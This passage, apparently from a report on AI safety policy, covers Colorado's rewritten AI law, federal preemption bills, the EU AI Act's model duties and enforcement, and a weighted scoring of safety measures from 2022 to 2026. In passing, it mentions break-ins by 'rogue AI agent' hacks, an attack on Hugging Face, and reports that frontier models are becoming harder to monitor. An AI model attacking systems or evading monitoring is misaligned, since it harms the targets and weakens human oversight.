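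Even if a court accepted the theory, it would barely affect the frontier laws, because publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident does not change a model's outputs to users. Discrimination laws are more likely targets, and the statement singles out Colorado's.

As of late November, the FTC's statement was still a proposal, and no court was known to have ruled on the theory behind it or struck down a state AI law at the task force's request.

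### Colorado's rewrite

According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive state AI law. It required companies to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Trump's order named the act as an example of a law that might force AI models to produce false results.

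Colorado's legislature had postponed the start of the state's AI law to 30 June 2026, and xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court before that date. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement on 27 April. Broadband Breakfast writes that Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled on the suits. This is consistent with the restraining order if "ruled" means deciding whether the law was valid, since a temporary order only suspends enforcement while the case continues. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

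A replacement bill, SB 26-189, reached the Colorado Senate on 1 May, four days after the restraining order (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May, the House passed it 57 to 6 on 9 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 law therefore never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The replacement removed:

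- the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination
- mandatory risk management programmes
- annual impact assessments
- the "high-risk" category, which legislators replaced with "automated decision-making technology"

A Holland & Knight alert on Mondaq (2026) ranks the second and third items among the old law's most burdensome requirements. The remaining requirements are mostly about notice. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system is involved in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, they get an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human review. Developers must give their business customers technical documentation. When a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

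Federal pressure probably affected when Colorado scaled back its AI law more than whether it did. Even the timing has another explanation, because the original law was only weeks from taking effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the new law to several years of negotiation between supporters of regulation and people worried about its cost. Many technology companies had said that the original law would drive business out of the state. The nearly unanimous votes also suggest that few legislators still wanted to defend the original law.

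The pressure continued after the rewrite. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's case could still delay the new law, and PPC Land (2026) reports that the FTC's July statement targeted the revised version.

Colorado's law concerned discrimination in automated decisions, a subject for AI ethics, and did little about catastrophic risk, so it was not an AI safety win. It is also a poor guide to what will happen to the frontier laws. It would have imposed costs on employers, lenders and insurers throughout the state, while SB 53 and its successors apply to a few very large developers, some of which already did much of what those laws require.

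### A White House letter to Utah

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

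The letter had no legal force and took almost no effort to send, yet it may have done more to stop a frontier safety rule than the executive order did. Utah's Republican legislators had reason to listen to a Republican president. Pritzker, a Democrat, signed Illinois's stricter law despite the same administration's opposition. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in the next session.

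Like Britain's missing AI bill, HB 286 never became law, so none of the four scores will register its defeat.

### Three versions of a federal law

Only Congress can override all the state frontier AI laws at once. The main proposal came from the Democrat Lori Trahan and Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill on the federal testing centre. It changed substantially between June and November 2026.

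| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Rules less protective than the bill |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date | Not known |
| Effect on the three frontier laws | Displaced, with similar federal duties in their place | Displaced, with broader federal duties in their place | Stricter rules survive |
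| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced on 23 July and sent to committee | Summary published on 19 November, without full text |

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the June draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, and listed other state laws that it would preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no distinction in the bill between federalizing and preempting a law, so "federalize" was a softer word for the same legal effect.

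DLA Piper (2026) points out that the draft's main safety duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress had then failed to renew them, companies would have had no federal duties. State laws could have applied again only if the states had kept them.

AI safety groups opposed the preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, against a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but did not think it justified overriding the states. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the three-year freeze. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters and reports that the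 co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, refused to treat the draft as a basis for talks.

The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption and, on paper, went further on safety than any of the three state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out several additions:

- The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding.
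- The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, which Illinois's auditors do not do.
- Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.
- Loss of control would count as a reportable incident, with no mention of death or injury. That definition would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law may not have.

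The bill would also cover more start-ups that spend heavily before they earn much. The state laws count a company as a large developer if it has $500 million in revenue. The bill's threshold would be $50 million for a company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas the bill covers. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt laws already in force.

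In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some of the critics' concerns but objected that preemption would start immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill text published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) supports this objection. It gives the largest developers up to a year to hire an assessor after the government first licenses one with capacity, with no guarantee of when that will happen. Carson also noted that the preemption clause, unlike the June version's, had no end date.

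Relying on one federal law carries another risk. The commerce secretary serves the president, so an administration that dislikes the emergency power can leave it unused. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue developers, but a state's case has to wait if the US attorney general sues over the same violation.

### Ceilings and floors

Trahan's November revision kept the idea of a national standard but changed how it would affect stricter state laws. Suppose Congress required companies to report serious incidents within seven days. California now allows 15 days and Illinois 72 hours. If the federal rule were a ceiling, seven days would replace both deadlines. If it were a floor, it would replace only California's, and Illinois would keep its stricter 72-hour deadline.

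A federal floor suits advocates because it raises the minimum everywhere and leaves stricter state laws in place. For companies, it removes much of the reason to want a federal law. Schruers argued on a panel in December that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

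The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws applies more to AI law in general than to frontier safety. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only three states have frontier safety laws, and those laws share a template.

A federal floor could still lead to disputes, because a state law can be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Illinois requires faster reports than the federal rule in the example, but it defines an incident more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does. Someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions, and that decision could determine which parts of the Illinois law stayed in force.

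The proposal moved much closer to the advocates' position in less than six months. ARI's campaign in Massachusetts may have contributed, but so may the attack on Hugging Face, the state lawmakers' letter and an election that gave Democrats less reason to bargain. The revision came just over two weeks after the election.

### The Democratic majorities of January 2027

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined AI package in December. Like the bill on the testing centre, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

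Democrats will then decide which bills reach a vote, so a broad ceiling like the 2025 moratorium has little chance without their help. A floor is more likely to pass the House but not much more likely to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have at least 56. Trump's order calls for a national law that forbids state AI laws in conflict with his policy, nearly the opposite of what Trahan now proposes. If he vetoed her bill, an override would need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat supported it.

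Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. She could then add the rules she wants on recursive self-improvement, but she would lose her most obvious route to Republican votes. Jung (2026) had argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that preemption would require a bipartisan deal even while Republicans controlled Congress. None of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

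The new Congress will also include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a House seat in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he wants federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protection. It also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll grouped AI with data centres, so it does not show how many of these voters were thinking about catastrophic risk rather than electricity bills.

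After the election, the administration's task force can keep suing and the FTC can finish its statement, because neither needs a vote in Congress. Democratic committee chairs can investigate both efforts.

More state laws are also possible. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They won attorney general offices in five new states, including Texas and Ohio. If some of these states copy the Illinois law, a federal ceiling would override more state laws, and more state officials would be ready to fight it.

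## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union has a single binding law on frontier developers that covers its whole market, while the US Congress is still debating one. The EU's law, the AI Act, regulates products ranging from chatbots to medical devices, and one chapter deals with general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to make it easier for businesses to follow. The amendments delayed many of the Act's rules by a year or more but barely changed the chapter on general-purpose models.

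### How the model rules entered the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use, with the strictest rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, this approach looked outdated, because one model could now serve thousands of uses its developer had not chosen. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

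Supporters argued that only a model's developer, not the smaller companies that build products on it, can test it thoroughly and fix its faults. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause petition of March 2023, had lobbied for such rules since before ChatGPT existed. The rules are therefore a clear policy win for AI safety, though some AI ethics researchers had also asked for them.

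The most serious opposition came late in the negotiations, in November 2023, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France and Germany also each had a young developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. Negotiators compromised in December by giving all developers of general-purpose models duties on documentation and copyright, but imposing safety duties only on those with the most advanced models.

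### What the rules require

The safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold ten times lower than the one in Biden's order and California's SB 53. Under Article 55 of the European Union's Act, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and document the results
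- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The risks include cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duty to reduce them goes further than SB 53, which requires a company to follow a framework it wrote itself. But the Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, so a lot depends on how the Commission interprets the Act.

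The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, so during the first year companies could break them without being fined.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

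### The code of practice

Thirteen independent experts drew up a code of practice that explains how to comply, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must prove compliance another way.

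| Chapters signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Safety and security only | xAI |
| None | Meta |

xAI therefore accepted the one chapter that matters most to AI safety advocates. Meta claimed that the code would restrict innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews (2025) reported. The Trump administration also objected. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

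An earlier copy of the European Commission's list of signatories to the code had 28 full signatories. Eight of them are no longer listed and one has been added, but the Commission's page gives no reason for the changes. All eight were small organisations, so the code still covers the same frontier developers. But DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of China's leading developers, are not on either version of the list.

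### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years, including both the high-risk rules and the model duties, which were due to begin a month later. The Commission refused, and the model duties began on time. Four months later the Commission itself proposed a delay, but only for parts of the Act other than the model duties. This proposal became the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026.

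The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the Act's calendar as follows:

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for breaking those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
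| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus did not change Article 113(b), which sets the start date for the model duties, though it rewrote the points before and after it. Its only change to the chapter on general-purpose models is that the Commission can no longer give a code of practice formal legal approval and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. This makes little practical difference, because companies can still rely on a code the Commission finds adequate.

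In some respects the Omnibus strengthened the Act. It put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. For those systems, officials can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices during an inspection. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. The amended Act requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but it sets no amount and leaves funding to the normal budget process.

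Legislators justified the delay by saying that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. This is plausible, and it helps explain why the duties for general-purpose models were not delayed. The code of practice for those duties was ready before they took effect, the Commission enforces them itself, and the leading developers had already signed it. The duties had also applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so delaying them would have meant suspending rules already in force.

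### Postponement and repeal

A count of policy wins should list postponed duties separately from repealed and surviving ones. The high-risk rules remain in the Act and will take effect without another vote, so counting them as repealed would overstate the loss. But counting them as surviving would leave out the delay, which is 16 months for the rules on listed uses and 12 months for those on products.

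This delay leaves the announcement total unchanged but reduces policy-years. It also lowers the surviving level for December 2026, because the rules on listed uses would have been in force since August. The rules on products would not have counted on that date even without the delay. The simplest solution is to record the old and new start dates and treat the duty as repealed only if legislators remove it.

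Some effects of a postponement are permanent. The high-risk rules generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a company can keep selling new units of an unchanged design without meeting the requirements. Each extra month of delay therefore exempts more systems. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

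A delay also gives opponents time to replace the rules before they take effect, as it did in Colorado. However, the Omnibus directs the Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time "to avoid further delays".

The loss is small for AI safety advocates because the high-risk rules mostly concern discrimination, fundamental rights and product safety. Few of them have much to do with catastrophic risk.

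### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can put pressure on a model developer in four main ways:

1. It requests documents and information.
2. It evaluates the model, either itself or through independent experts.
3. It tells the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It imposes a fine.

The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) give evaluators strong rights of access. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't see how officials are testing the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the Act.

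The summer's break-ins gave the Commission an early reason to use these powers. Two days before the powers took effect, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies may have done this because of the Act's reporting duty or to stay on good terms with a regulator. Either way, OpenAI told the Commission directly about an attack that California's law may not have required it to report.

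The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The article dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

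Mätzler also reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The amended Act lets companies decline a simple request about AI systems, but for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company that ignores a request or gives false or incomplete information. The August requests were therefore probably binding despite their title. In an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called them binding and said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not name.

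In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU had been affected, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of early December, the Commission was not known to have imposed a fine, opened a formal proceeding or compelled an evaluation of a model. It had visibly used only the mildest of its powers under the Act, which isn't surprising four months after they began. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, including by taking models off the market. The groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

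The Commission may not have that capacity yet. In September it was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute can already test such models but has no legal right to access them. The Act's reach is also uncertain. It applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so a model that a developer uses only internally could fall outside the rules. The Commission would not say which models were involved in the incidents or whether they were available in Europe.

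### Who can change the Act

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so no national government or parliament can repeal it. The Commission normally has to propose any change. A majority in the European Parliament must then agree, along with at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

But the process can be quick when the institutions agree. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 (the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)), and it was law by the end of July. The main protection for the model duties is therefore the broad agreement needed to remove them. That requirement doesn't protect enforcement, because the Commission doesn't need anyone else's vote to decide not to investigate a company.

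The Act has been through one political transition, a much milder one than the American transition of January 2025. The outgoing Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, voters elected a new Parliament in June, and a new Commission took office in December. Right-wing parties gained seats, but the centre-right European People's Party remained the largest group, and one of its members, Ursula von der Leyen, stayed on as Commission president.

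The Commission's priorities did change. It put more emphasis on competitiveness and simpler rules, withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and proposed the Omnibus. But it also published the code of practice, refused to delay the model duties and began enforcing them on schedule. The next parliamentary election is due in 2029, when the duties will have applied for nearly four years.

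## The 2022–2026 record under four ways of scoring

The list of AI safety wins has twelve measures, including the EU's duties on model developers. Ten have taken effect, and two of those have since ended: Executive Order 14110 and Anthropic's promise to pause. The table shows the status of the ten on 4 December 2026, and every count that follows uses the same date.

| Measure | Announced | In force from | Ended or changed | Text in force | Share functioning | Changes of government faced |
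|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Same day | No | Yes | 0.5 | US 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | 19 September 2023 | Same day | Withdrawn 24 February 2026 | No | 0 | None that could end it |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Same day | Revoked 20 January 2025 | No | 0 | US 2025 |
| UK institute | 2 November 2023 | Same day | Renamed February 2025 | Yes | 1 | UK 2024, UK 2026 |
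| US institute | 2 November 2023 | Same day | Renamed June 2025 and autumn 2026 | Yes | 0.5 | US 2025 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | March 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Yes | 1 | EU 2024, before the duties began |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Same day | No | Yes | 0.5 | UK 2024, US 2025, UK 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No | Yes | 1 | None |
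| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Same day | No | Yes | 0.5 | None |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Same day | No | Yes | 0.5 | None |

The other two measures, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, start on 1 January 2027. Until then they count only as announcements.

A law's announcement date is the day it was signed or, for the EU, the day Parliament approved it. For both institutes, it is the last day of the Bletchley summit, and using a day earlier or later would not change the results.

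The list omits failed bills, the defeated federal moratorium, the EU's code of practice and OpenAI's safety framework. The code is left out because it is a way of complying with duties already on the list, and OpenAI's framework because the Seoul commitments cover company frameworks. Anthropic's promise to pause has its own row because it came eight months before the Seoul commitments and went further.

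### Weights and shares

A plain count of twelve would treat a company's promise as equal to a statute. The weights below give more credit to measures that are harder to ignore:

- 1 for a promise
- 2 for an executive instruction, such as the decision to set up an institute
- 3 for a binding duty
- 4 for a binding duty with penalties

These weights are a judgement, since nobody has shown that one statute is worth four promises, and there is a good case for other scales. Some individual weights are also debatable. Executive Order 14110 gets a 3 for its reporting duty, though the penalties available under the Defense Production Act could justify a 4. The EU's duties get a 3 for their first year, when the Commission could not fine anyone, and a 4 since August 2026.

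The level on a given date t is the sum of each measure's weight multiplied by the share of it still functioning:

L(t) = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ(t)

wᵢ is the weight of measure i, and sᵢ(t) is 1 if the measure's activity continues much as advocates wanted, 0.5 if it continues in part or outsiders can't tell, and 0 if it has stopped or not yet begun. Policy-years are the sum of L over every day, divided by 365.25.

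The companies' 2023 commitments get 0.5, close to the average score Wang and colleagues gave the signatories. The Seoul commitments also get half credit, because signatories may weaken their frameworks if they publish the change. The American testing centre gets full credit until 2 June 2026 and half after that, since it apparently still tests American models but has stopped publishing the results. Executive Order 14409 gets half because its framework is unpublished, and the September accord gets half because companies have until the end of the year to hire auditors.

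SB 53 gets full credit because companies have to comply with it, although no enforcement action is known. A sceptic could give it half.

### The four scores

The arithmetic for the ten measures is as follows:

| Measure | Weight | Points on 4 December 2026 | Days in force | Weighted days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1,232 | 1,232 × 0.5 = 616 |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | 1 | 0 | 889 | 889 |
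| Executive Order 14110 | 3 | 0 | 448 | 448 × 3 = 1,344 |
| UK institute | 2 | 2 | 1,128 | 1,128 × 2 = 2,256 |
| US institute | 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1,128 | 943 × 2 + 185 × 1 = 2,071 |
| EU duties | 3, then 4 | 4 | 489 | 365 × 3 + 124 × 4 = 1,591 |
| Seoul commitments | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 927 | 927 × 0.5 = 463.5 |
| SB 53 | 4 | 4 | 337 | 337 × 4 = 1,348 |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 185 | 185 × 1 = 185 |
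| White House accord | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 66 | 66 × 0.5 = 33 |
| Total | 21 | 13.5 | | 10,796.5 |

RAISE and SB 315 add 8 to the announcement total, bringing it to 29. The surviving level is 13.5. The 10,796.5 weighted days equal 29.6 policy-years.

Finding the peak means tracking the level over time. The level reached 8.5 when the two institutes opened in November 2023 and 9 with the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Trump's revocation of Biden's order cut it to 6 on 20 January 2025. It returned to 9 on 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties began, and rose to 13 when SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's rewrite lowered it by a point in February 2026, fines in the EU restored that point in August, and the September accord brought the level to 13.5. The peak therefore equals the surviving level, and by this measure advocates have more in force now than at any earlier time.

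Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Method | Announcement total | Peak level | Surviving level | Policy-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and shares as above | 29 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 29.6 |
| Equal weights | 12 | 6 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Functional survival ignored | 29 | 17 | 17 | 33.6 |
| Equal weights, functional survival ignored | 12 | 8 | 8 | 18.7 |

The second row is the only one in which the surviving level is below the peak. With equal weights, losing Anthropic's promise lowers the level as much as losing a statute would, so the level peaked in the first weeks of 2026, after SB 53 took effect and before Anthropic's rewrite. It has since fallen by half a point.

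Ignoring functional survival makes the record look better. Of the 21 points that ever took effect, 17 (81%) were still in force if only the text is considered. The figure falls to 64% when the score also reflects whether the measures still function. Most of the gap comes from Washington, where the testing centre, Executive Order 14409, the accord and the 2023 commitments account for 3 of the 3.5 points lost.

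The last row also gives a crude hazard rate of about one ending per nine policy-years, though this rate is based on only two endings, which had quite different causes.

Moderate changes to individual shares don't alter the overall result. Halving SB 53's share would lower the surviving level to 11.5, still above the 9 points of Biden's last months. If the American centre lost half its value when Lutnick changed its remit in June 2025, a year earlier than assumed here, the total would fall by one policy-year and the surviving level would stay the same.

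The total doesn't show where the measures come from. On Biden's last full day in office, measures that the White House or a federal agency had set up or requested accounted for 5.5 of the 9 points. By December 2026 they accounted for 3 of 13.5, while California, the EU and Britain accounted for 10. An advocate who had worked only on federal policy would be right to say things had got worse.

The level should rise again on 1 January 2027, to 19.5 if nothing else changes. RAISE will add 4 points, and SB 315 will add perhaps 2 until its audits and safety frameworks begin a year later.

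### Biden's order and California's law

The ranking of Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 depends on the scoring method. If each has a weight of 1, both score 1 on announcement total and on peak. The law scores higher on surviving level, at 1 to the order's 0, but the order scores higher on policy-years, at 1.23 (448 days) to the law's 0.92 (337 days).

On 4 December 2026, California's SB 53 and Biden's order tie on two scores, SB 53 leads on one, and the order leads on one. If SB 53 stays in force, it will match the order's 448 days on 25 March 2027 and lead on that last score afterwards.

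With the weights, SB 53 matches the order 112 days earlier. The order earned 3 points a day and accumulated 1,344 weighted days over its whole life. SB 53 earns 4 points a day and reached that total on 3 December 2026, the day before the count. If the order also earned 4 points a day, for the penalties available under the Defense Production Act, SB 53 would not match it until 25 March 2027.

The score also depends on the start date. If the count starts with Commerce's mandatory survey, the reporting duty operated for only 360 days. If the two policies are weighted equally, SB 53 passes that total in the last week of December 2026. A policy-year score can therefore change the winner of a close comparison three times within four months, depending on assumptions that reasonable people dispute, so it is better suited to comparisons with large gaps.

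### The three periods

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, an event that Semafor called effective altruism's second major crisis in a year. Together with the change of president in January 2025, these dates divide the record into three periods:

| | FTX to OpenAI crisis | OpenAI crisis to change of president | Since change of president |
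|---|---|---|---|
| Length in days | 371 | 430 | 683 |
| Weight announced | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Weight announced per year | 8.9 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Peak level | 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Level on the last day | 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Policy-years | 0.6 | 10.3 | 18.6 |
| Average level | 0.6 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

All four scores were zero before FTX collapsed, so the scandal could not have reduced them, whatever it did to the reputation of effective altruism. The first wins on the list came eight months after the collapse.

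The latest period leads on every raw total, partly because it is the longest. The period between FTX and the OpenAI crisis had slightly more announcements per year, 8.9 to 8.0, but the latest period still leads on average level.

Of the four scores, only announcements support the claim that influence fell after the OpenAI crisis. The weight announced per year dropped from 8.9 to 4.2. Peak, surviving level and policy-years all rose, because the measures adopted in 2023 stayed in force and the Seoul commitments were added to them.

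Even the fall in announcements depends heavily on using Altman's firing as the boundary between the two periods. Biden's order and the two institutes, which account for 7 of the earlier period's 9 points, were all announced in the eighteen days before the board fired him, though officials had clearly been preparing them for months. Moving the boundary back three weeks would give the earlier period 2 points and the later one 12, so announcements would rise instead of fall. The date given to the EU's Act matters almost as much. The political deal of December 2023 and the vote of March 2024 both put it in the later period, but Parliament's first vote for model duties, in June 2023, would put it in the earlier one.

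The change of president did more visible damage. The level fell by a third in one day and took 194 days to recover. But the size of the fall and the strength of the recovery depend on the weights. If every measure counts the same, the fall is a fifth, and the average level since January 2025 is 4.8, the same as in the period before. The gain under Trump appears only if statutes count for more than promises, an assumption that seems right given how Anthropic's promise ended.

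### Published verdicts on influence

Commentators have announced the decline of AI safety about once a year and its revival nearly as often. They usually base these judgments on attention, money or the direction of debate. In the few cases where they mention rules, they use different scoring methods without saying so.

Cowen judged the movement by its peak, which he placed in March 2023, but he was measuring public prominence. No measures had been adopted by then. According to Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), a summary of his column, he saw hundreds of pending state bills as the biggest obstacle to AI development. He expected some form of federal consolidation, since earlier rushes of state legislation had usually ended that way. Two and a half years later, Congress had not overridden the states, and one state had a frontier law in force. Cowen was right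 that Congress was unwilling to restrict AI, but he gave too little weight to measures that already existed or that states might pass.

Two reviews of 2024 describe a strong year for the AI safety movement followed by a weak one. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* says the industry's more profitable vision "drowned out" warnings of catastrophe that year, after a 2023 that had looked like the start of a renaissance. Techdirt's *2024*, written by a critic, acknowledges that the movement influenced Congress and the EU in 2023, then describes a backlash. It presents the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 as cautionary tales.

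Both reviews compare what each year produced, which is close to counting announcements. By that measure they are right about the direction, though the eighteen days before the OpenAI crisis explain much of the contrast. Techdirt's two examples score differently by the surviving level. SB 1047 never became law and adds no points, while the EU's duties supply 4 of the 13.5 points in force. SB 1047 also shows how little popularity determines whether a bill becomes law. Fortune (2024) cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill, and more than a hundred Hollywood stars had backed it the week before Newsom's veto.

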